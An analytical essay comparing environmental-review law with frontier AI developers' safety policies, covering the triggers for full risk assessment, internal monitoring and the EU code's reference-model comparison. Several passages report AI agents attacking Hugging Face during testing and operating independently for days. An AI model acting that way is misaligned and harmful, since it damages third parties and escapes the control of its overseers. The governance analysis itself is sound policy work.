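A court that rejects a finding can return it to the agency for more work. It can also cancel the approval that depended on the finding (vacatur) or issue an injunction ordering the activity to stop. When deciding whether to cancel, judges consider how serious the fault is and how much disruption canceling the approval would cause.

The pipeline case involved all these remedies. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left the approval in place in 2017 while the Corps did more work. He reasoned that the errors seemed curable and that the Corps had a good chance of justifying its conclusions. In 2020, after the Corps had failed to justify them, he ordered an EIS, cancelled the easement and told the company to empty the pipeline.

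The D.C. Circuit upheld the first two orders in 2021. It reversed the shutdown order because the district judge had not made the findings that an injunction requires. The pipeline therefore kept carrying oil without valid permission to cross the federal land, and the court left the Corps to decide how to respond.

The company argued that canceling the easement was pointless because the Corps would easily justify granting it after writing an environmental impact statement (EIS). The judges instead considered whether the Corps could justify skipping the EIS. Under the company's approach, an agency confident in its final decision would have little reason to finish the study before construction began.

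In *Bosworth*, the judges ordered an injunction against the Forest Service's exclusion until the agency had assessed it properly. The injunction did not cover projects approved before the lawsuit began in October 2004, and the district court could exempt later ones that were nearly complete. The judges used a test that made an injunction easier to get if the NEPA claim was strong, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the ordinary test applies in NEPA cases too. Challengers must show that they face irreparable harm, that money would not repair it, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction.

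A law review comment, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vacatur and Remand of Dakota Access Pipeline Easement*, criticizes judges and scholars for studying the standards of review closely while neglecting remedies. The criticism is fair, because the tribes won on every disputed point of science and the risk they had sued over still remained. Stopping a project also becomes more expensive as construction advances, so if an agency acts quickly on a weak finding, the project can still operate after the agency loses in court.

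### Deference since 2025

Appeals courts had read NEPA documents closely for decades before the Supreme Court told them to show more restraint in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned the Utah crude oil railway that reformers cite. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the D.C. Circuit had cancelled the federal rail regulator's approval of the line because the regulator had not adequately considered foreseeable effects, such as those of extra drilling upstream and refining downstream.

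The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0 in May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that the lower court had failed to give the regulator "substantial judicial deference" and that NEPA did not require a study of projects separate in time or place from the railway. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* (2025) quotes the instruction that judges "should not micromanage" the depth, length or detail of a statement if the agency's choices are reasonable. The ruling also makes it easier for projects to continue after an agency loses, because a court need not always cancel an approval while the agency corrects its analysis, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* (2025) notes.

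Commentators disagree about how much the decision changed. Columbia Law School (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. In the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Glicksman (2025) objected that sweeping deference had become a bedrock principle "all of a sudden". The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the decision and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. Lower courts developed the close scrutiny seen in the forest and pipeline cases largely on their own.

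The decision was about the contents of an EIS, so it does not settle how closely judges should examine a decision not to write one. The Court's words fit better with deference in both cases, because it described deference as the central principle of NEPA cases in general. A finding that effects are insignificant also depends on expert judgment about facts. But judges have a good reason to look harder at short findings. If a judge overlooks a gap in an EIS, the public still has hundreds of pages of other information, while the same gap in a short finding may concern the only hazard that mattered.

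The older rulings are also weaker now that the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations are gone. *Standing Rock* relied on a regulation that told agencies to consider whether a project's effects were "highly controversial", and *Bosworth* relied on one that defined cumulative impact. Challengers can still argue that an agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem, but judges now defer more to the agency.

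In *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's short assessment of a 1,000-foot gas pipeline across the Mexican border. The commission did not regulate the pipeline of more than 150 miles that would bring the gas through Texas, so it had left out that line's effects. The judges applied *Seven County* and accepted the omission.

The government did worse in the case of the divided golf course redesign, which Lowenstein Sandler presents as evidence that courts' deference to agencies has limits. The cases suggest that an agency may leave a project that somebody else regulates out of its review, but may not divide its own project into parts. But the golf course ruling is preliminary, and neither case involved expert criticism as detailed as the tribes' criticism of the pipeline.

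When courts are more deferential, agencies have less reason to pad a document against every possible lawsuit, but also less reason to answer an expert whose criticism is inconvenient.

### Stricter tests in California and Europe

California's rule for conflicting expert evidence comes from *No Oil, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (1974). The city had allowed exploratory oil drilling in Pacific Palisades, a coastal neighbourhood, without an environmental impact report. The state's supreme court held that an agency must prepare a report whenever someone can make a "fair argument", based on substantial evidence, that a project may have a significant effect. The court also faulted the city for approving the drilling before putting its conclusion about the environmental effects in writing.

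Speculation and unsupported opinion do not count as substantial evidence. But in *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988), a state appeals court held that an agency may not benefit from its failure to gather data, and that a missing study can make a limited argument for harm more plausible. California agencies therefore have a strong reason to investigate early and agree on safeguards before they publish. They also have a reason to order a full report on a small project if a determined opponent can afford an expert. A federal agency has less reason to look for hazards that nobody has studied.

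The EU's Habitats Directive is stricter about safeguards. It requires an "appropriate assessment" of any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected wildlife site. In *People Over Wind* (case C-323/17, decided in 2018), the Irish forestry company Coillte planned to connect a wind farm to the electricity grid by cable. The work could wash sediment into a river where a rare freshwater mussel lives. Consultants concluded that the project did not need the full assessment, partly because of measures to protect the river.

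The EU Court of Justice ruled that screeners may not count measures meant to avoid or reduce harm to the site. It reasoned that needing such measures implies a significant effect is likely, and that the full assessment should determine whether they would work. After that assessment, with narrow exceptions, authorities may approve a project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed. A developer who passed screening by promising safeguards would avoid that test. The EU's general screening rules are more lenient and let authorities count safeguards.

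Under *People Over Wind*, developers gain nothing at the screening stage by making optimistic promises about safeguards. They also have one less reason to make a project safer early, and they have a motive to describe safeguards as ordinary design features. In *Eco Advocacy* (case C-721/21, decided in 2023), the Court allowed screeners to count standard features that a developer would include regardless of their effect on the site, so lawyers can now argue about what a feature is for. A rule like *People Over Wind* for AI would stop a developer from citing its filters on weapons requests as a reason to skip the full assessment.

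### Faults that recur

The forest, pipeline and golf course cases involve five faults that an author can look for before publishing a finding:

- missing reasons, where the agency calls effects minor but gives no method or figures that lead to that conclusion;
- splitting, where officials divide one project into parts small enough to escape review;
- ignored cumulative effects, where each project looks harmless because nobody has added it to its neighbours;
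- unanswered criticism, where an expert identifies a specific gap and the agency ignores it or replies to a different point;
- vague safeguards, which nobody has to carry out or nobody has shown to work.

Readers can easily miss that safeguards are vague, because a list of them looks reassuring. The Forest Service's report described possible protective measures, but the exclusion did not require any. The Ninth Circuit contrasted this with an earlier case in which the same agency had modelled the effects on water quality and ranked the measures by how well they were likely to work. In that case, the agency had also planned the monitoring and decided what would happen if a measure failed.

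Officials can fix splitting by reviewing the whole project. Cumulative effects are harder to deal with, because the damage may come from unrelated projects and no single file covers them all. Somebody has to review the whole programme, or at least limit how many projects are allowed in one place.

### Whether lawsuits improve decisions

In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court sided with the reformers on litigation. Jones Day reports that the majority blamed intrusive judicial review for delaying or blocking many projects and for making "litigation-averse agencies" prepare ever longer statements. An agency that cannot predict which omission a judge will fault has good reason to cover everything. In the pipeline case, the district judge examined four criticisms and said he had many to choose from.

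But the courts would still have rejected both findings if the agencies had only made them longer. The Forest Service already had data on 2,500 projects, but it needed to explain the 12 harmful ones and estimate the combined effect of the rest. The Corps spent more than a year on its second analysis and still did not discuss the 2012 study of leak detection. A shorter document that dealt with those points would have been easier to defend.

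It is hard to tell whether lawsuits lead to better decisions. Plaintiffs choose the very few federal actions they challenge, so the cases are a poor guide to the quality of ordinary findings. Nobody can count the findings that officials improved because they expected a challenge. Delay can also cause harm, as Judge Kleinfeld feared, because an uncleared forest may burn while the agency finishes its analysis.

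The reformers are right that open-ended demands for more analysis are burdensome. Answering specific objections from qualified people takes much less work, often only a few pages, and requiring critics to object in time keeps the duty manageable. The Corps could have met that duty on leak detection by explaining, before it granted the easement, why a system that was usually not the first to detect a leak would work under a lake, where nobody could see the oil.

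## How AI developers decide which releases get the full assessment

Few AI developers have had to defend a short finding in court. The main limits on their screening are rules they wrote themselves, in documents usually called frontier safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. To judge a short finding, a reader needs to know which releases the company's policy covers, what triggers deeper testing, who decides, and what the company publishes.

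### Anthropic's earlier two-step rule

Until February 2026 Anthropic screened its models in two steps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- on automated tests in risky domains, the model had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would bring;
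- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capabilities had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment, but the rule did not give the officer the power to waive one.

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it. Developers improve models both by using more computation in training and by finding better algorithms, but a count of operations measures only the computation. To compare a new model with a baseline, an evaluator plots how test scores have risen with training compute, finds the compute at which that trend reaches the new model's score, and divides it by the baseline model's compute. The resulting ratio is K = S⁻¹(s) / C₀, where S(C) is the score the trend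 predicts for compute C, s is the new model's score, and C₀ is the baseline's compute. Anthropic's trigger for a full assessment was K ≥ 4.

Suppose a family of models gains 5 points on a biology test with each doubling of compute, and the last fully assessed model scored 50. The threshold of four times the compute is two doublings, so a score of 60 triggers a full assessment. A new model that scores 58 has about three times the baseline's effective compute and doesn't need one. A model that scores 60 does, even if its developer used better methods and no extra compute.

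Small improvements also added up under this rule, because each new model was compared with the last one to get the comprehensive assessment. Two threefold improvements in a row make a ninefold one, so the second release would have triggered another comprehensive assessment.

Anthropic described effective compute as a fairly new concept and its measurement as an open research question. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It had no metric for later improvements, so it evaluated them at fixed intervals, originally every three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Some of that year's evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step before it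 answered.

Anthropic's comprehensive assessment had to map the likely routes to harm, test versions of the model without safety training, and forecast how far results might improve before the next round. The company aimed to finish it within about a month. If staff could not show that the model was far enough below a danger threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

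### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains neither the compute multiple nor the preliminary assessment. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

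Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. Between reports, a new public model gets its own analysis only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. An internal model gets one only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. Anthropic's policy does not define "significantly" by a score, a multiple or a period of time.

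The baseline has also changed, and can now be an earlier analysis published in a Risk Report, a system card or "other public artifact". If every system card contains some analysis of the relevant risks, each release can become the baseline for the next, and a series of modest improvements might never trigger a separate analysis. The old rule prevented this by keeping the baseline at the last comprehensive assessment. The regular Risk Report reduces the problem because it must eventually cover every public model, but it may appear months after customers start using one.

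A missed trigger also has different consequences now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. If a model wrongly passed the preliminary assessment, Anthropic could therefore miss a required pause. Under version 3, most of the equivalent commitments are recommendations for the whole industry, and the public mainly loses a timely analysis when a trigger is missed.

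The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the reports. They also need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's share of the risk small. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. It is required to use an outside reviewer only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

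Anthropic has good reasons to distrust the fixed numbers it gave up. It found that specific testing methods went out of date and that a short deadline produced worse tests. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. These are weaker reasons for having no number at all, because an outsider could have challenged an estimate of three times the baseline's effective compute but has much less to challenge when the company says that a model is not "significantly" better.

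### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company must assess a release or update if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. The thresholds, "High" and "Critical", cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The framework gives four examples of covered deployments:

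- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally;
- any agent, including one used only inside the company, that substantially extends the frontier of capability;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it or download its weights;
- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" gain in capability.

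Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it has distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. But discovering an unexpected gain requires testing the update, and OpenAI's framework does not require its tests for updates that seem ordinary.

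OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations on every covered model. These are automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include expert red teaming, studies in a biology laboratory, or tests by outside evaluators. The advisory group also rules on whether an ambiguous release is covered. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions.

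OpenAI introduced this arrangement because it was releasing models more often. It argued that it could periodically use deeper work to check whether the quick tests were reliable. It also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A score just below an indicative threshold is therefore weak evidence of safety, although the advisory group may accept it and end the review.

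OpenAI took the deeper step with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations, and concluded by 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet duties under Californian and EU law, adds "light touch evaluations". OpenAI "may from time to time" run these when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed, to check whether the model needs more safeguards or its official report needs an update. The company also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models every six months. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a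 month, or if the model qualifies under the EU's rule on similarly safe models. The exception for a planned successor avoids duplicate work only if OpenAI releases that successor on time.

OpenAI's main framework is due for revision. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. The dangerous behaviour had occurred during testing, before any release, but OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs. Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a significant number of research workloads stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

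Under one replacement rule, OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, Astra's less capable sibling. In November OpenAI added that it had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. However, Version 2 appears to be the latest framework it has published. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first.

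### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, first set testing intervals similar to Anthropic's. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, it aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In *Version 2.0*, it planned to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities.

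Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below the critical level. A model that passes the threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so staff write a response plan.

The gap needed between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how fast scores are rising. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 on some test, scores have been rising by 4 points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert threshold must be no higher than 68, or a model could pass both scores between tests. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the company must lower the threshold to 56 or test every six weeks. An alert threshold set during a slow year can therefore fail to give a warning once progress speeds up.

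A "notably more capable" rule ignores small improvements, so it can miss a model that starts just below the danger level and needs only a small improvement to cross it. An alert threshold catches that model. Anthropic had partly provided for this case in version 2.2, which let the Responsible Scaling Officer set a limit lower than fourfold for further training if a model was barely under a threshold. But a model can improve greatly from a low base without setting off an alert threshold, so the threshold works only for dangers that somebody has already described and found a way to measure.

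Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called for a risk assessment at the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The assessment is holistic, builds on the early warning tests, and ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Google DeepMind's own staff still decide what counts as "material".

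### A looser rule

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has relied mainly on pass marks. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 accepted a model for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. These criteria are easy to check, which is a real advantage over "significantly more capable". But they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. A model could become far better at designing a pathogen and still pass by refusing to discuss it, so the pass mark gives no signal that experts should look more closely. xAI had released Grok 4 the month before without a system card, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. It published a model card in August.

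| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases covered | all public models; internal models with much greater risks | releases that might reach a threshold and whose risks no existing report covers | new frontier models; later versions with material gains |
| Trigger for further work | staff judge a model "significantly more capable" | quick-test scores, or a request from the advisory group | a score at the alert threshold, or a material gain |
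| Who decides | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | internal governance bodies |
| What the public gets | system cards; a Risk Report every three to six months | results for "major deployments" | model cards |

### The rules in use

Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest example of a release that was exempt from full assessment under numerical criteria. Anthropic released it in August 2025, 75 days after Claude Opus 4. The company stated in an addendum to Opus 4's system card that Opus 4.1 met neither condition for a comprehensive assessment. It ran automated tests anyway and kept the stricter safeguards it had adopted for Opus 4. Readers could see which rule applied, which model was the baseline, and what the company had done beyond the minimum.

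The addendum still depended on the quality of the older assessment. Anthropic had put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons. The finding for Opus 4.1 was therefore a mitigated finding, reliable only to the extent that those safeguards worked.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, acknowledged that system cards are voluntary but replied that they are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing a developer has done. The next day, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The promise excluded GPT-4.1 only because OpenAI had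 decided it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation a month later, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, saying that the model added no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3, its leading reasoning model. That is a reasonable argument for a short finding. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have checked the comparison on the day GPT-4.1 came out. A court reviewing an environmental finding would have disregarded an explanation first given a month after the decision.

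Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later. It attributed the delay to the first release being experimental, and said documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the card sparse and objected that it came weeks after the public got the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

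The critics had the better argument, because "experimental" describes how finished a product is, and unfinished products can be dangerous. Google DeepMind later disclosed in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models that 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability, though not the level itself.

In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed. The model was an incremental release specialised for programming, and the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that critics claimed OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully) and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that these safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction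 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

The framework's text supports the critics more than OpenAI. It uses the phrase "in conjunction with" to describe the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside that description includes protection against misalignment for any large-scale internal deployment of a High cyber model, with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard has no purpose unless the risk it addresses is present. The requirement would then depend on autonomy, for which the framework sets no measurable threshold. Fortune observes that the models in the Hugging Face attack reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition.

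The rules were easier to apply to Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic ranked it below models the company had already analysed, so version 3.4 required no separate analysis. Version 2.2 would probably have excused it too, since the company had assessed Opus 5.5 only weeks before. But a rule that ranks models by general capability does not account for a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task, a possibility that Haiku's RNA result had raised.

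### What each kind of trigger misses

A compute trigger is hard to manipulate, and it is available early because a developer knows the size of a training run before it begins. But it misses models that improve after pretraining. OpenAI's framework says recent advances in reasoning have unlocked new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A developer can use reinforcement learning to train an existing model to use hacking tools, producing a much more dangerous system with a small fraction of the original compute. Measuring effective compute would help only if the developer measured it again after that further training.

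Requiring a full assessment after a set time catches small improvements that build up slowly, including better prompting and tools that outsiders develop for an unchanged model, but it misses a sudden jump in capability within the interval. Six months was a cautious interval when major models came out a year apart, but Anthropic's six releases between 30 June and early October 2026 could all have fallen within one.

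Test scores come closest to measuring danger, but they miss a release that changes what a model can access and not its ability. If a developer gives last year's model access to users' email and payment accounts, its scores on biology and hacking tests stay the same, but the potential harm from a hijacked model rises. The same applies when a company publishes a model's weights, giving up control over its safeguards. OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions directly covers this kind of release. Scores also stop working as a trigger when the reference model already gets nearly everything right, because the test then cannot show a fourfold improvement.

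Staff judgment can respond to all these cases, including ones no rule anticipated. It fails when everyone in the company regards a release as routine, because nobody thinks to ask whether it needs the full assessment. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company later withdrew, was such a release. Judgment is also the only one of the four triggers that the people who want to release the model can influence directly.

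Because these weaknesses differ, a policy should use several triggers and act on whichever comes first. Anthropic's old rule used both compute and time, and staff could require an extra assessment but not waive one. The thresholds were crude and needed replacing as training methods changed. The limit on staff discretion was sound, and Anthropic's account of its difficulties with testing gives no reason for dropping it.

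### What outside comparisons found

Outside reviewers have repeatedly complained that the thresholds are vague and that the companies apply them to themselves. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of the leading developers by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment. It recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, notify the authorities when a model crosses one, and end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before employees adopt a model widely.

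*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the company's rules, welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels and a stronger security standard but finds the new governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company. The policies METR compared all express an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but that commits the companies to very little.

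The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 as better organised than its predecessor and clearer about how evaluations lead to safeguards. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally leave out how confident OpenAI must be that they work. None of the three companies' screening rules specifies how sure staff must be that a model falls below the trigger before they skip the deeper tests, either, although Anthropic's version 2.2 did put the burden of proof on the company once a comprehensive assessment had begun.

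The speed of safety reviews has also drawn criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A shorter review can be just as good if automation has replaced slow manual work, and OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests for that purpose. Outsiders could judge whether this had worked if OpenAI published how often a deep dive overturned the automated tests' results.

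These comparisons rely mostly on documents, so they are better at finding missing commitments than broken ones. Anthropic has promised to have a third party review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The review will cover procedure and not outcomes, so it could confirm that the right executives approved a finding that a model was not "significantly more capable" without checking whether the finding was correct.

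## Relying on an earlier model's assessment under the EU code of practice

Anthropic's staff decide for themselves whether a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has more detailed rules for comparing models. Appendix 2 of its safety chapter lists the conditions under which a developer may call a new model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and so avoid some outside scrutiny.

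### Who the code binds

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to make them safe and secure. The code describes one way to do that. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means.

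The signatories listed by the European Commission include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to *AI Act* by the law firm UGGC Avocats. The firm writes that signing should bring a presumption of compliance. That seems too strong, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported more modestly that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code also informs the Commission's assessment of the alternative methods used by companies that refuse to sign.

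The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, many of those models will be well behind the frontier, and their developers will have good reason to use the comparison rule.

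### Choosing a safe reference model

A developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so one model can be a safe reference for biological weapons and not for cyberattacks. For a given risk, a safe reference model must meet three conditions:

1. Its developer put it on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, the model must have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report.
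2. The company relying on it can see enough of its characteristics, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The allowance for older models is generous, because such a model may count as safe merely if nobody has reasonable grounds to think otherwise. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the chapter appeared. All three can therefore meet the first condition without the code's full assessment. The developers had tested these models, but under their own company rules.

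The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the Act. Appendix 2 sets no end date for using them as references. The allowance is mainly useful for small models, and it matters less as models improve, because a new flagship model would outscore all three reference models and fail the comparison.

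### What the new model has to show

The new model must also meet three conditions for each risk:

1. After identifying the model's risks in the normal way, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario for how the harm could happen.
2. The model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
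3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

To meet the benchmark condition, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. One score above that margin fails the condition unless the gain is minor. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5 on part of the RNA test, so a developer using Opus 5 as the reference would have to explain why that gain did not materially raise the biological risk, even though Haiku's average was lower.

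Developers must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. A margin m would require Nᵢ + m ≤ Rᵢ, so that the new model scores clearly below the reference, while the allowance ε for small increases lets it score slightly above. The two provisions are compatible if the margin depends on the quality of the evidence. A tie may be enough when the measurements are precise and the developer knows both models well, but noisy tests require a clear gap. The code gives no figure for m or ε. The next section covers the arithmetic of test error.

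Better safeguards cannot make up for substantially higher scores, because a new model has to meet the benchmark condition as well as the others. *People Over Wind* had a similar effect, since in that case the EU's highest court stopped screeners from counting protective measures. But the reference model's clearance may depend on safeguards. If filters on weapons requests made that model's risk acceptable, a new model with weaker filters could fail the third condition even with identical scores.

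### What the finding removes and what remains

The finding removes five duties, and the risks it must cover vary from one duty to another.

| Duty the developer can skip | What the finding must cover |
|---|---|
| Having independent outside evaluators test the model before release | the risk they would test |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and any available reasoning | the same risk |
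| Updating the report on its most capable models every six months | every risk the developer has identified |
| Publishing a summary of the model's report | unclear |
| Publishing a summary of the company's safety framework | all of the company's models |

The fourth row is unclear because the code exempts "a similarly safe or safer model" from publication without specifying a risk. A developer that had cleared a model on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk might claim the exemption for the whole report. This would be a poor reading, since a finding about biology would keep the cyber results from the public. The last exemption will rarely apply, because a company's own reference model would normally have to be similarly safe to yet another model.

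The developer must still do most of its own work. It must identify the risks, run the benchmarks, decide whether each risk is acceptable, maintain safeguards, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Its report to the AI Office must explain how the reference model and the new one meet their conditions, and why no outside evaluator took part. Monitoring may become more demanding. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about real-world use.

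Appendix 2 does not exempt developers from the rigorous internal evaluations of a full assessment. The code never substitutes "light-weight benchmarks" for expert red teaming and uplift trials, although the name can suggest that it does. However, it refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the full process when it describes what happens if a reference model loses its status. A developer could cite that phrase, together with the principle of proportionality and the permission to reuse earlier work, to defend a smaller set of internal tests. Its case would be weaker than that of a developer that skipped only the duties in the table.

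The rule is therefore narrower than a finding of no significant impact in US environmental law, which lets an agency skip the full study. As written, the rule still requires a developer that uses Appendix 2 to do the full study, and mainly exempts it from independent checks.

### Lighter-touch evaluations

An Appendix 2 comparison is separate from the "lighter-touch" evaluations, the screening tests that the code requires throughout a model's life. The developer chooses when to run these tests and justifies the choice in its safety framework. The trigger can be the passage of time, the amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, more computing power for each answer, or new tools.

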